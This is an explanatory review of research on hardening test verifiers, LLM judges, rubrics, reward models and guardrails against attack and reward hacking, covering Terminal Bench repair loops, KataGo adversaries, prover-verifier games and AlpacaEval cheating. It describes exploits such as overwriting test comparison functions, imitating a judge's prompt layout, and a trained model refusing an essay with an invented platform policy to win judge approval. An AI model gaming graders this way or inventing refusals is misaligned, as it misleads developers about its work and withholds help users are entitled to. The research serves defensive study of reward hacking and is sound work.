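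The loop's stopping rule can also mislead. In one variant, the hacker couldn't read the code and tasks didn't share patches. After two rounds, the hacker could find no more attacks, so the loop classified the verifier as robust. But the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 still beat it in 61% of attempts without hints, the same rate as before any hardening.

### Fifteen rounds on Terminal Bench

The October experiment avoids much of this problem by using fresh attacks. Zeng and colleagues used the relatively weak GPT-5.6-Luna to harden verifiers for 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. At several points they froze the verifiers and had Claude Opus 5, which knew nothing about the earlier rounds, attack each one three times. In one condition Opus 5 could read the current verifier, and in another it had neither the code nor any hints. Since the attacker's effort and knowledge stayed the same within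 each condition, each curve is a direct estimate of s(j, j) for one kind of attacker.

| Point in the loop | Success with the code | Fall per round since previous row | Success without the code | Fall per round since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After isolation, before round 1 | 96.1% | – | 30.1% | – |
| After round 2 | 76.8% | 9.7 points | 18.3% | 5.9 points |
| After round 5 | 72.9% | 1.3 points | 13.1% | 1.7 points |
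| After round 10 | 67.0% | 1.2 points | 12.7% | 0.1 points |
| After round 15 | 63.1% | 0.8 points | 12.1% | 0.1 points |

Against attackers who can read the verifier, the gains from repair shrank sharply after round 2 but hadn't stopped by round 15. The last drop in attack success, from 67.0% to 63.1%, is only 12 of 306 attempts and could be chance. The drop since round 5 is 30 attempts, which is less likely to be chance. At the latest rate of 0.8 points per round, attack success would take about 80 more rounds to reach zero, and the decline has been slowing. Repair made progress on these tasks, since fresh attacks became about a third less successful, but the results fit both very slow convergence and a plateau at a high success rate.

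The curve for attackers without the code looks much more like a plateau. Opus 5 succeeded in 40 of 306 attempts after round 5 and in 37 after round 15. But the plateau may reflect the limits of the loop's hacker rather than those of the verifiers. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop with a hacker that couldn't read the code, Opus 5's success rate without the code levelled off at around 25%. With a hacker that could read the code, it levelled off at about 12%, so a more capable hacker might lower it further.

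The stopping rule may also flatten both curves. A task normally leaves the loop once Luna has failed three times against a repaired verifier, even if a stronger model could still beat it. Later rounds therefore probably change fewer verifiers than early ones.

Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. After round 15, Opus 5 with the code beat 73 of the 102 verifiers at least once, and it succeeded in 193 of its 219 attempts (88%) on those tasks. It failed all three attempts on each of the other 29. Hardening seems to have stopped this attacker from beating some verifiers but left most of the others nearly as easy to beat as before. A developer choosing training tasks could run a fresh round of attacks to find which ones to leave out.

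Fifteen rounds with one fixed hacker can't show where the curves would end up if the hacker improved too. The 102 tasks were also limited to ones Luna could both solve and hack. Luna may find fewer of the weaknesses in harder tasks, and the solver check would be less useful on tasks Luna can't solve.

### Weaker models hardening against stronger ones

A developer may need to harden verifiers against models that don't exist yet. To simulate this, Zeng and colleagues hardened the verifiers with weaker models and attacked them with three stronger ones. For hardening, they used Luna on Terminal Bench and on SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, and GPT-5.6-Terra on KernelBench. The table shows attack success after isolation and after the full loop.

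| Benchmark | Attacker | With the code | Without the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.9% → 49.3% | 19.9% → 7.8% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% → 63.1% | 30.1% → 12.1% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4% → 40.2% | 19.9% → 8.2% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 86.5% → 66.2% | 46.9% → 20.2% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 95.1% → 74.2% | 62.8% → 35.1% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% → 71.8% | 63.2% → 27.5% |
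| KernelBench (53 tasks) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9% → 62.9% | 0% → 0% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 92.5% → 81.1% | 3.1% → 0% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% → 44.0% | 1.3% → 1.9% |

The loop helped against all three attackers when they could read the code, with gains of 11 to 41 points. Without the code, Opus 5 originally beat 295 tasks across the three benchmarks. By the end, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. Isolation accounts for part of this improvement, and for nearly all of it on KernelBench.

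Much of the protection comes from the weak hacker reading the code when the strong attacker usually doesn't. When Luna's loop ran without access to the code, Opus 5 with the code still succeeded 91.2% of the time on Terminal Bench, compared with 63.1% after the normal loop. A weak model can therefore harden a verifier against a stronger one, but a stronger model that can read the code will still find many holes.

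The June results on Terminal Bench were similar. Over 77 tasks, the loop cut the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks without hints from 39% to 17%, but only from 50% to 39% for attacks based on published exploits. The pass rate for honest solutions also fell, from 76% to 65%, even though a live solver had checked the patches. Zhong and colleagues describe a task about debugging a statistical model in which the fixer's patch compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This stopped agents from faking the result but also rejected solutions that legitimately improved the model.

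### One large repair, and repair without checks

Repeating the cycle is worthwhile only if it does better than collecting many attacks and fixing them all at once. Zeng and colleagues tested this by gathering up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated Terminal Bench verifier and then making one repair. In the gated version, but not the ungated one, the repair had to pass the same checks as patches in the loop. The table gives Opus 5's results, along with those of a 15-round loop that skipped the checks.

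| Method | Attack success with the code | Attack success without the code | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 96.1% | 30.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, gated | 83.3% | 24.5% | 93.8% |
| One repair, ungated | 72.5% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fifteen rounds, with checks | 63.1% | 12.1% | 91.2% |
| Fifteen rounds, without checks | 57.5% | 7.5% | 71.2% |

Against attackers with the code, the loop did 20 points better than the gated repair, which is the fair comparison because both used the checks. The ungated repair came closer to the loop but rejected many more honest attempts. The loop's advantage may be partly due to its budget, as it cost about six times as much to run. However, repeated search itself probably helps, because the loop had already overtaken the gated repair after two rounds, with a success rate of 76.8%.

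Dropping the checks produced the lowest attack rates in the table but also the least useful verifiers. The pass rate for honest attempts had already fallen to 74.8% after two rounds. By the end, all three honest attempts had failed on 27 of the 102 tasks, compared with 2 when the checks were on. Some of the apparent security gain may come from verifiers that reject almost everything. In training, this could make reward hacking worse, because if no honest solution passes, an exploit is the only way to earn the reward.

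### How the weak points moved in one task

In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Zeng and colleagues describe how the attacks on the task's verifier changed as the fixer repaired it.

After isolation, the system still copied the agent's entire project folder into the new workspace, so an agent could replace the real tests with its own. The fixer restricted copying to the one file that needed changing and added tests that the agent couldn't touch. The hacker then put code in that file to disable a function from NumPy, a standard numerical library, that the tests used to compare results. When the fixer wrote a separate comparison function, the hacker's code located it in the running test program and overwrote it. The fixer responded by writing the comparisons directly into the tests.

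The hacker next tried making up answers for the particular test cases, skipping tests, and ending the program early. The fixer made the verifier work out the correct answers independently and confirm that every test had run. In the final evaluation, Opus 5 with access to the code failed in all three attempts against this verifier but succeeded in all three against the version with one large repair. That version still relied on the NumPy function because none of the stored attacks had led the fixer to replace it.

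The weak point moved several times here, but the repairs still made progress because they removed things the attacker needed, such as access to the tests and to the comparison function. Three failed attempts are still weak evidence, because an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row.

After five repairs to the verifier for a KernelBench task about averaging numbers, the hacker failed three times and the loop marked the verifier as robust. Opus 5 then got around the verifier by moving the calculation to the CPU, where the timer, which measured only the GPU, didn't count it.

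### Rubrics that an LLM judge applies

In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a shorter version of the cycle on rubrics. One model writes tasks, mostly medical in the main experiments, with a rubric for each. Before a task enters training, an adversary reads its rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. An LLM judge scores both, and the adversary's lead is its score minus the honest answer's.

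The adversary wins unless the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher. After a win, the system looks for new criteria that favour the honest answer, rewrites the task and rubric, and runs a new attack. It does this at most twice, then uses the task for training even if the adversary still wins. During training, it also checks for cases where the rubric scores the worse of two answers higher, and repairs those rubrics.

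In 247 of 293 cases (84%), the adversary found a new exploit after the first patch made during training. Yet in the separate admission test, its average lead on 2,796 rewritten tasks fell from 0.43 to 0.01. These results can both be true because the first counts how often the adversary succeeded and the second measures the size of its lead.

For example, an exploit earned all 19 points on a rubric about shoulder injuries in adolescents, while the honest answer earned about 9. One criterion gave credit to any answer that "mentions the clinical significance" of a missed displacement. The repair added a 6-point criterion that required a specific consequence, which only the honest answer had given. If the judge's other verdicts stay the same, the exploit now scores 19/25 = 0.76 and the honest answer 15/25 = 0.60. The exploit's lead has fallen from 0.53 to 0.16, but the adversary still wins because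 the honest answer needs to lead by 0.20.

At admission, only 22% of the rewritten tasks reached that margin, so the adversary still won on the other 78%, even though its average lead had almost disappeared. That is close to the 84% during training, although the two figures come from different stages.

The 0.01 figure is probably too favourable. The system adopts a rewrite only if the new attack has a smaller lead than the old one, and Dai and colleagues report the lead from that same attack. Most rubrics start with about three positive criteria, so a single changed verdict can move a score by a third. The system therefore tends to adopt rewrites that happen to face a weak attack and discard those that face a strong one. Another attack on the adopted rubrics would probably find a larger lead.

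Even if the measurement of 0.01 were accurate, it would be a modest achievement, because it means that a deliberately useless answer scores about as well as a sincere one. The repaired rubrics may still help in training, because the model being trained doesn't try to be useless. Adding the adversary raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical tasks written by physicians, from 0.506 to 0.533. The score was 0.424 without either the adversary or the system's other improvements to its tasks and rubrics, so most of the total gain came from those other improvements.

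The judge itself never changed in this experiment. Dai and colleagues sorted 12,147 exploits from training and found that a third contained wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalised. Another 29% depended on vague wording, and in 14% the rubric's expected answer was wrong, outdated or only one of several defensible choices. Better rubrics can fix all three problems, but they can't stop a judge from accepting an answer because of a stock phrase.

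### Old and new attacks on a guardrail

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) hardened a guardrail over four rounds. The guardrail was an LLM, GPT-4o-mini, that used a written list of rules to decide which prompts to block, much like a judge with a rubric. In each round, an attacker had up to 30 attempts to get each harmful request past the current rules. GPT-4o-mini also read the successful prompts and wrote new rules, which the team tested on harmless prompts.

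The guardrail improved against fresh attacks. It blocked none of the harmful requests at first and 45% in the last round, and the average number of attempts per successful attack rose from 1.50 to 11.09. However, 55% of the requests still got through in the last round, and four rounds are too few to show where the improvement would level off.

Huang and colleagues also replayed old attacks on later guardrails and found that the later versions did better. This shows that new rules didn't undo the protection from old ones. They present the result partly as evidence of resistance to new attacks, but it doesn't support that, because the test as they define it covers only attacks that had succeeded in the same round or an earlier one. GPT-4o-mini had therefore already seen every prompt in the test when writing the rules. In the notation used earlier, the test measures s(i, j) for attacks older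 than the guardrail, while the 45% comes from s(j, j).

The team also tested the guardrail on prompts from four outside collections, where there was less room for improvement. On JailbreakBench, for example, the original guardrail already blocked 96%, and the final one blocked 99%.

### Nine rounds of Go

An earlier experiment on the board game Go had a similar design and a more discouraging result. The best Go programs play far better than people, but in 2023 researchers found that a weak program could beat them with an odd strategy. The weak program led its opponent to form a ring of stones that the opponent wrongly treated as safe, then captured it. Human players can easily learn to defend against this.

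Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness from KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They trained it against the latest attacker, retrained the attacker against the improved program, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo played about 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers. But the attacker from the last round won 42% of its games even when the program used 65,536 search steps per move. Training this attacker took 26% as much computing power as training the program. Another attacker, which started from an early version that hadn't yet learned the ring strategy, won 81% of its games when the program used 512 search steps per move, which is still enough for superhuman play. Training it took less than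 5% as much computing power as training the program.

Both attackers had found new versions of the ring strategy. People can hardly tell these versions apart, but the program learned to defend against each one without learning the general idea. Omni-Judge similarly memorised particular strings when Li, Wu and Liu hardened it, but in the program's case, nine rounds of training didn't fix the problem.

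The Go experiment also shows that attacks can become less successful without the program becoming robust. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the programs they had trained against, but the last attacker beat those same programs, even when the programs searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. Anyone who had stopped the experiment after round 8 might have thought the program was becoming robust.

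*Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary, reports that the hardened KataGo's robustness did not transfer to attackers it hadn't seen, though finding new attacks took more computing power than attacking the original KataGo. According to the paper itself, however, this extra protection appeared only when the program searched more deeply. At a low search setting, the new attacker learned to win sooner than the original attacker had against the undefended program.

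Later work on language models has been more positive. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker and a defender trained against each other on prompt injection, and the defender's resistance to held-out attacks rose almost steadily. But attackers often settled on a narrow set of strategies, which could make a defender look stronger than it is. Training each attacker against several defenders produced more varied attacks. In *CHASE* (2026), Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues report results from a single cycle of attack and defence. They trained a model to refuse harmful requests that an attacker had learned to disguise. This cut the harmfulness score of its replies by 43% on average across five held-out kinds of attack, but by only 20% to 28% for one that rewrites its prompts in response to refusals.

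### From test scripts to LLM judges

The curves for verifiers probably overstate how well LLM judges can be hardened, because verifiers can be isolated from the attacker. On Terminal Bench, before any repair, isolation cut the success rate of Opus 5's attacks based on published exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%. When Zeng and colleagues ran fifteen rounds of attack and repair without isolation, 82.0% of those attacks still succeeded. A judge can't be isolated from the attacker's text in the same way, because it has to read the answer it is grading. A developer can still remove obvious imitations of the judge's instructions or hide parts of the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues did with the question.

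Repairs to a script are also more precise. If the verifier runs submitted code without permission to change the tests, every attack that needs that permission fails. Retraining a judge changes how it treats all answers, and the effects can be hard to predict, as they were with Omni-Judge. Editing a rubric falls in between, because the wording is exact but the judge still has to interpret it.

Honest answers are also harder to check when the task is an essay or a medical summary. A stored solution to a programming task either passes the patched tests or doesn't, but someone has to decide which essays or summaries deserve to pass. Dai and colleagues use an honest answer from the same model as their standard, so a repair may simply favour whatever that model tends to write.

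A judge may have an advantage because each repair applies to everything it grades. On KernelBench, where all the tasks use the same kind of verifier, Zhong and colleagues let the loops share patches, and the final verifier for one task contained defences from 13 other tasks. An LLM judge doesn't need a separate step to share repairs, but its remaining weaknesses also affect everything it grades, so a phrase that fools it once may work on thousands of questions.

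The guardrail and rubric experiments come closest to testing LLM judges. In both, attackers gained less after repair but still often succeeded. Neither experiment retrained the judging model. A direct test would retrain that model for ten or more rounds and search for new attacks on every version, using several kinds of attacker and a fixed budget.

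## Experiments in which the attacker is a model trained against the judge

Most attackers in the experiments so far were programs or agents that someone had told to fool a grader. A model in training gets no such instruction, but it can accidentally produce an answer that the judge wrongly rewards, and then produce more like it.

### How training finds a judge's errors

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question. Training weights each answer by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. The higher an answer's weight, the more likely the model becomes to write similar answers. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each accepted answer gets about 0.5. A wrongly accepted answer therefore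 changes the model most on hard questions, where few other answers pass.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of a judge's errors a model would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of them that use a given trick, and FPR is the share of those that the judge accepts. At 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 1% of answers and works 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. Each reward makes the trick more common, and it then earns rewards faster.

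Lyu and colleagues tested this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, seven judges and 14 known tricks, such as answering with a lone bracket or with "Thought process:". The model used these tricks spontaneously only 19 times in 174,760 answers. A trick does no harm if the model never tries it, even if it would nearly always fool the judge, so they first planted the tricks in the model's fine-tuning data at different rates. A trick took hold in 12 of the 33 training runs that followed, always on hard questions. The first trick to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest acceptance rate from the judge in only 6.

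Lyu and colleagues also simulated a patch by blocking the winning trick and repeating the run. Both times, a different trick took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. Fixing one weakness at a time may achieve little within a run. But a judge can resist many tricks at once. xVerify, a small judge built for checking answers, accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 0.4% of questions, and no run exploited it.

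### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to quality as a model keeps training against an imperfect grader. Their graders were reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model took the place of the human raters and its scores counted as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the team then trained language models against the smaller ones. The measured score kept rising throughout. The true score rose, peaked and fell, following the formula

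R = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. α represents the initial gain, and β how quickly the reward model's errors undo it. If α is three times β, the true score peaks at a distance of about 7.4 and is back at its starting value by about 20.

Larger reward models and more training data led to higher true scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting point had about the same effect as stopping early.

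Gao and colleagues also used the formula to predict what would happen if a developer retrained the reward model k times during a run:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This implies that the peak comes k times as far out and is k times as high, which would be very good for hardening. But the prediction assumes that α and β stay the same, meaning that each new reward model is as reliable on the answers it now scores as the first was on the original ones. A defender would need to establish that this holds. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction, and they expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that stronger ones might not follow the same curves.

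Later experiments found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* found the pattern with rubrics. In one medical experiment, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The decline was worse in a science experiment, where the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

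### When the source of the true scores is also fooled

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with LLM judges. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the true scores, and smaller judges learned to imitate it. Some judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first. Models trained against the judges that scored immediately eventually got lower true scores whatever the judge's size, although larger judges delayed the decline. For models trained against judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, true scores kept rising, fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps.

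The team read the answers and found that the model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to fool gpt-oss-120b as well. When asked for an essay on habits for success, it refused, invented a platform policy against writing essays, and added a note approving of its refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 answers the team inspected. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge on the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. Two other models trained the same way did less well.

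Liu and colleagues had already rewritten the judge's instructions to block tricks from a preliminary experiment, but the model still found this one. Several later attempts to block it by changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions also failed.

Comparing answers in pairs had made judges much harder to fool with fixed attacks, but it didn't help against a trained attacker either. A model trained against a pairwise judge learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real requests from the user and marked down the rival answer for ignoring them.

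A rising "true" score is therefore convincing only if its source is hard to fool. Mahmoud and colleagues reduce the risk of a fooled source by counting a criterion as met only when all three models on their panel agree, but one trick could still fool all three. Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this risk.

### Training runs with and without hardening

Li, Wu and Liu used such problems to test whether hardening a judge protects a training run. They trained a tiny model (0.5 billion parameters) against Qwen3-30B, both in its original form and after ordinary hardening on attack strings. They did ten runs with each version of the judge, and each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 answers. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 answers.

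| Dataset | Judge | Mean false positives per run | Median | Collapsed runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Unhardened | 655 | 168 | 5 of 10 | 15.4% |
| MATH | Hardened | 42 | 40 | 0 of 10 | 19.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Unhardened | 665 | 86 | 3 of 10 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Hardened | 27 | 17 | 0 of 10 | 12.8% |

A few very bad runs dominate the unhardened averages. In the worst one, on GSM8K, the judge wrongly accepted 5,629 of the 8,000 answers. The medians are a better guide, and they fell by roughly 80% on both datasets. The count of collapsed runs is weaker evidence on GSM8K than on MATH. If hardening made no difference, all three GSM8K collapses would still fall among the unhardened runs about 11% of the time, while all five MATH collapses would do so less than 2% of the time.

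About 88% of the wrongly accepted answers in the unhardened runs were empty. After hardening, accepted empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74 across both datasets, even though hardening had focused on other tricks. As in the string tests, Qwen3-30B seems to have learned to reject replies without answers in general.

In two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, the model's answers still shrank to fewer than 30 words on average, so unstable training may have contributed to the short answers, along with the judge's errors.

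Li, Wu and Liu also did three runs with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model against the unhardened judge. This model solved more problems honestly and exploited the judge less, with 96, 164 and 191 false positives, so none of the runs reached the threshold for collapse. They report no runs of this model against the hardened judge, so how much hardening helps against larger models is unknown.

Two other judges performed very differently in training than in the string tests. One of them, General-Verifier, had been the hardest to fool with strings found on other models, yet all five training runs against it collapsed, and it wrongly approved about half of all answers. General-Verifier writes out a rationale before it decides. When an answer broke off before reaching a result, it made up the missing result and approved the answer.

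Omni-Judge had failed nearly all the string tests on mathematics, but training against it didn't collapse even without hardening. The small model never wrote the chat markers that fool this judge. In Lyu and colleagues' formula, FPR was high but p was close to zero. A larger model, or one whose fine-tuning data contained such markers, might have written them.

The hardened Qwen3-30B judge passed an adaptive test, because the model being trained against it could use any attack that worked. But that model was a weak attacker, and the test covered only mathematics.

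### Two rounds of attacks on reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to find attacks on purpose. Their attacker is a language model that learns to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the other model's, the attacker earns

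R₁ − λR₂,

as long as R₁ is higher than the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise it pays a large penalty. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21, while an answer that scores 1 on both earns −9.

The second reward model replaces human raters here, but it works well only when the disagreement is large. The size of the disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality among ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation among the attacker's answers (−0.70). Bukharin and colleagues therefore kept an attack only if the target scored it above average and the disagreement was unusually large.

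The attacks exposed weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human raters confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the reward model. For one reward model, human raters confirmed 83% of the attacks but an LLM judge, Llama 405B, confirmed only 24%, so the judge may have wrongly accepted many of the same answers.

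To harden a reward model, the team paired each attack with a better ordinary answer, added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model, and stopped after two rounds because the attacker no longer succeeded. Language models trained against the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In the experiment where another reward model supplied the true scores, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher than with the ordinary reward model, so the main benefit was a later and gentler decline.

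Two rounds were enough to defeat this attacker, but the gain was still limited to two to three times as many steps. One likely reason is that the attacker can find only errors on which two reward models disagree. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that groups of reward models share systematic errors, so combining them reduces reward hacking but doesn't end it.

Adding more attacks of the same kind didn't help, and using many more than 1,000 made the final results worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar and that the reward model overfit to them, as Omni-Judge seems to have done with its 50 training strings.

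### Five rounds with known answers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran more rounds and could check correctness more reliably. They trained two language models, a judge (the "verifier") and a larger "prover", against each other on school arithmetic problems with known answers. The prover learned a "helpful" role, in which it earned rewards for correct solutions that the judge scored highly, and a "sneaky" role, in which it earned rewards for wrong solutions that the judge scored highly. In each round, the team trained a new judge on solutions from the starting model and all earlier rounds, then trained a new prover against it.

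Robustness was measured as the number of steps needed to train a new sneaky model against each judge until its wrong solutions scored as highly as correct ones. This number generally rose over five rounds. After the initial round, a judge a hundredth of the prover's size (measured by training computation) withstood all three kinds of attacker for 8,000 steps. A judge a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three until round 4.

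The attacks that still worked became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single wrong step. People working under a time limit seemed to catch fewer of the later solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have been flawed.

In another version, closer to an ordinary training run, the prover had no roles and was trained only to maximise the judge's score. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, and those solutions were then added to the next judge's training data. The number of steps needed to push accuracy below 20% also tended to rise from round to round. Against some judges, accuracy eventually stayed at 20% or above for all 8,000 steps. Among judges up to a hundredth of the prover's size, larger ones reached this point in fewer rounds.

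This is the best evidence from training runs that repeated hardening can converge, at least against an attacker with a fixed budget. It also agrees with the argument for keeping old attacks in the training set, since each judge learned from every earlier round. But the conditions were favourable, because the team knew the right answer to every problem and used only one fairly easy dataset. For one size of judge, they also chose the mixture of old and new solutions by checking whether robustness increased, so that judge's upward trend is partly a result of the selection.

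Other setups did worse. With a different reward for the two roles, the number of steps to a successful attack fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose again only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions had developed distinct styles, so the judge could separate them without learning to spot errors. Robustness also didn't improve in the two-role version when the judge was as large as the prover. A similar model's mistakes may have been easier for the prover to predict, though the team couldn't rule out that poorly chosen settings were the cause.

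### Rubrics that change while the model trains

For tasks without known answers, some developers now update the rubric during training. A fixed rubric stops distinguishing between answers once the model meets most of its criteria, and further gains may then come from tricks. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to research questions on the web, is an early example. In its main set-up, as *EvoRubric* (2026) describes it, GPT-4.1 writes new criteria based on the model's current answers and the existing rubric. The system adds the new criteria to a pool and filters out those that aren't informative. Training doesn't change GPT-4.1, so the criteria still depend on something outside the model being trained, but they can cover only the problems that GPT-4.1 detects.

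Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the rubric writer as well. At each step, the model produces several answers and the writer several rubrics, and a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric. The model's reward is its average score. The writer earns rewards for rubrics that spread the answers' scores apart, for criteria that differ from each other, and for similarity to a rubric prepared in advance. It also earns a reward if its rubric helps the model revise its answers. This last reward is the average of

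S(a′, R*) − S(a, R*),

where a is the original answer, a′ is the revised one, and R* is the prepared rubric.

The prepared rubric keeps the writer tied to real quality. Spreading the scores apart can't, because a rubric that ranked the answers in exactly the wrong order would spread them just as well.

Ding and colleagues also tried a version without prepared rubrics. It drops the reward for similarity and scores the revision with the writer's new rubric, R, so the reward becomes the average of S(a′, R) − S(a, R). Here the model and the writer could drift together. Suppose the writer adds a criterion for ending with a confident summary. Some answers have one and others don't, so the criterion spreads the scores. The model then raises its score by adding a summary when it revises. Both earn their rewards even though the answers are no better. A penalty for moving away from the starting model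 slows this drift, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments such a penalty had little more effect than stopping training early.

Ding and colleagues report that this version still improved the model. But the same DeepSeek judge scored answers in both training and evaluation, so an error the model learned to exploit could have raised both scores.

Other methods use different anchors. *EvoRubric* keeps a permanent set of basic criteria and adds new ones to it. RLCER selects criteria by whether meeting them correlates with a correct final answer, so it works only on questions that have one. Rubric-ARM trains its rubric writer and judge on labels showing which of two answers is better. *EvoLM* (2026) uses no outside labels, which makes it easy to apply to new subjects but more prone to drift. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training starts. This avoids drift between the model and the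 rubric writer, but it can't counter tricks that appear only later.

Researchers mostly compare these methods by the trained model's benchmark scores. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), for instance, reports the highest average over eight benchmarks among the methods it tested. A high average doesn't show whether the final rubrics are harder to exploit than the first ones. Kirchner and colleagues' test could be adapted to measure this. The developer would freeze the rubric writer at several points in training, train a new model against each frozen version, and have people check how many training steps pass before the answers start to worsen.

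## What has happened to benchmarks and AI reviewers in public use

Public benchmarks and conferences offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Some of it is cheating by entrants or models that people discovered in real results. The rest comes from researchers who attacked a benchmark on purpose, which shows what an attacker could do but not what entrants and models actually do.

### AlpacaEval and the length of answers

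AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one from a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. According to AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard*, people who want to add a model run the judge on its answers themselves and then submit the results. They can therefore try out different answers on the judge before submitting.

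AlpacaEval's judge favoured long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this by varying the baseline model's instructions about length. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. AlpacaEval's designers had originally not corrected this bias because people showed a similar one. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, models exploited the bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

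The correction estimates how much length sways the judge and then removes that part. For each model, it fits

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(m + φ × tanh(d) + q),

where m stands for the model's overall quality relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers (in standard deviations), φ is the effect of length, and q adjusts for how hard the instruction is. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and tanh makes each additional bit of length matter less. Setting d to zero gives the win rate the model would be expected to have if both answers were equally long.

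With the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, while several open models that wrote long ones fell 8. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the bias. These results come from real entries, but they can't show whether developers padded answers deliberately or their training drifted towards longer ones.

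The correction created a new weakness. An entrant could cut most of its answers to a few characters and keep only those that beat the baseline at about the same length intact. The formula would then attribute the losses to length and predict wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. They added a penalty that discourages large values of φ, which reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still above the uncorrected 3.7%.

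### The same answer to every question

Six months later, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested a "null model" that ignores the question and always gives the same answer. Simple attempts to persuade the judge, such as text claiming to meet every criterion, won less than 1% of comparisons. They then wrote an answer that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the judge mistook it for a new comparison between two empty answers. This scored 76.8% with the length correction. Adding a prefix found by random search raised the score to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard.

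The length correction had made the ranking of ordinary models more accurate, but it raised the null model's score by almost ten points, from 76.9%, because the null model's output was short.

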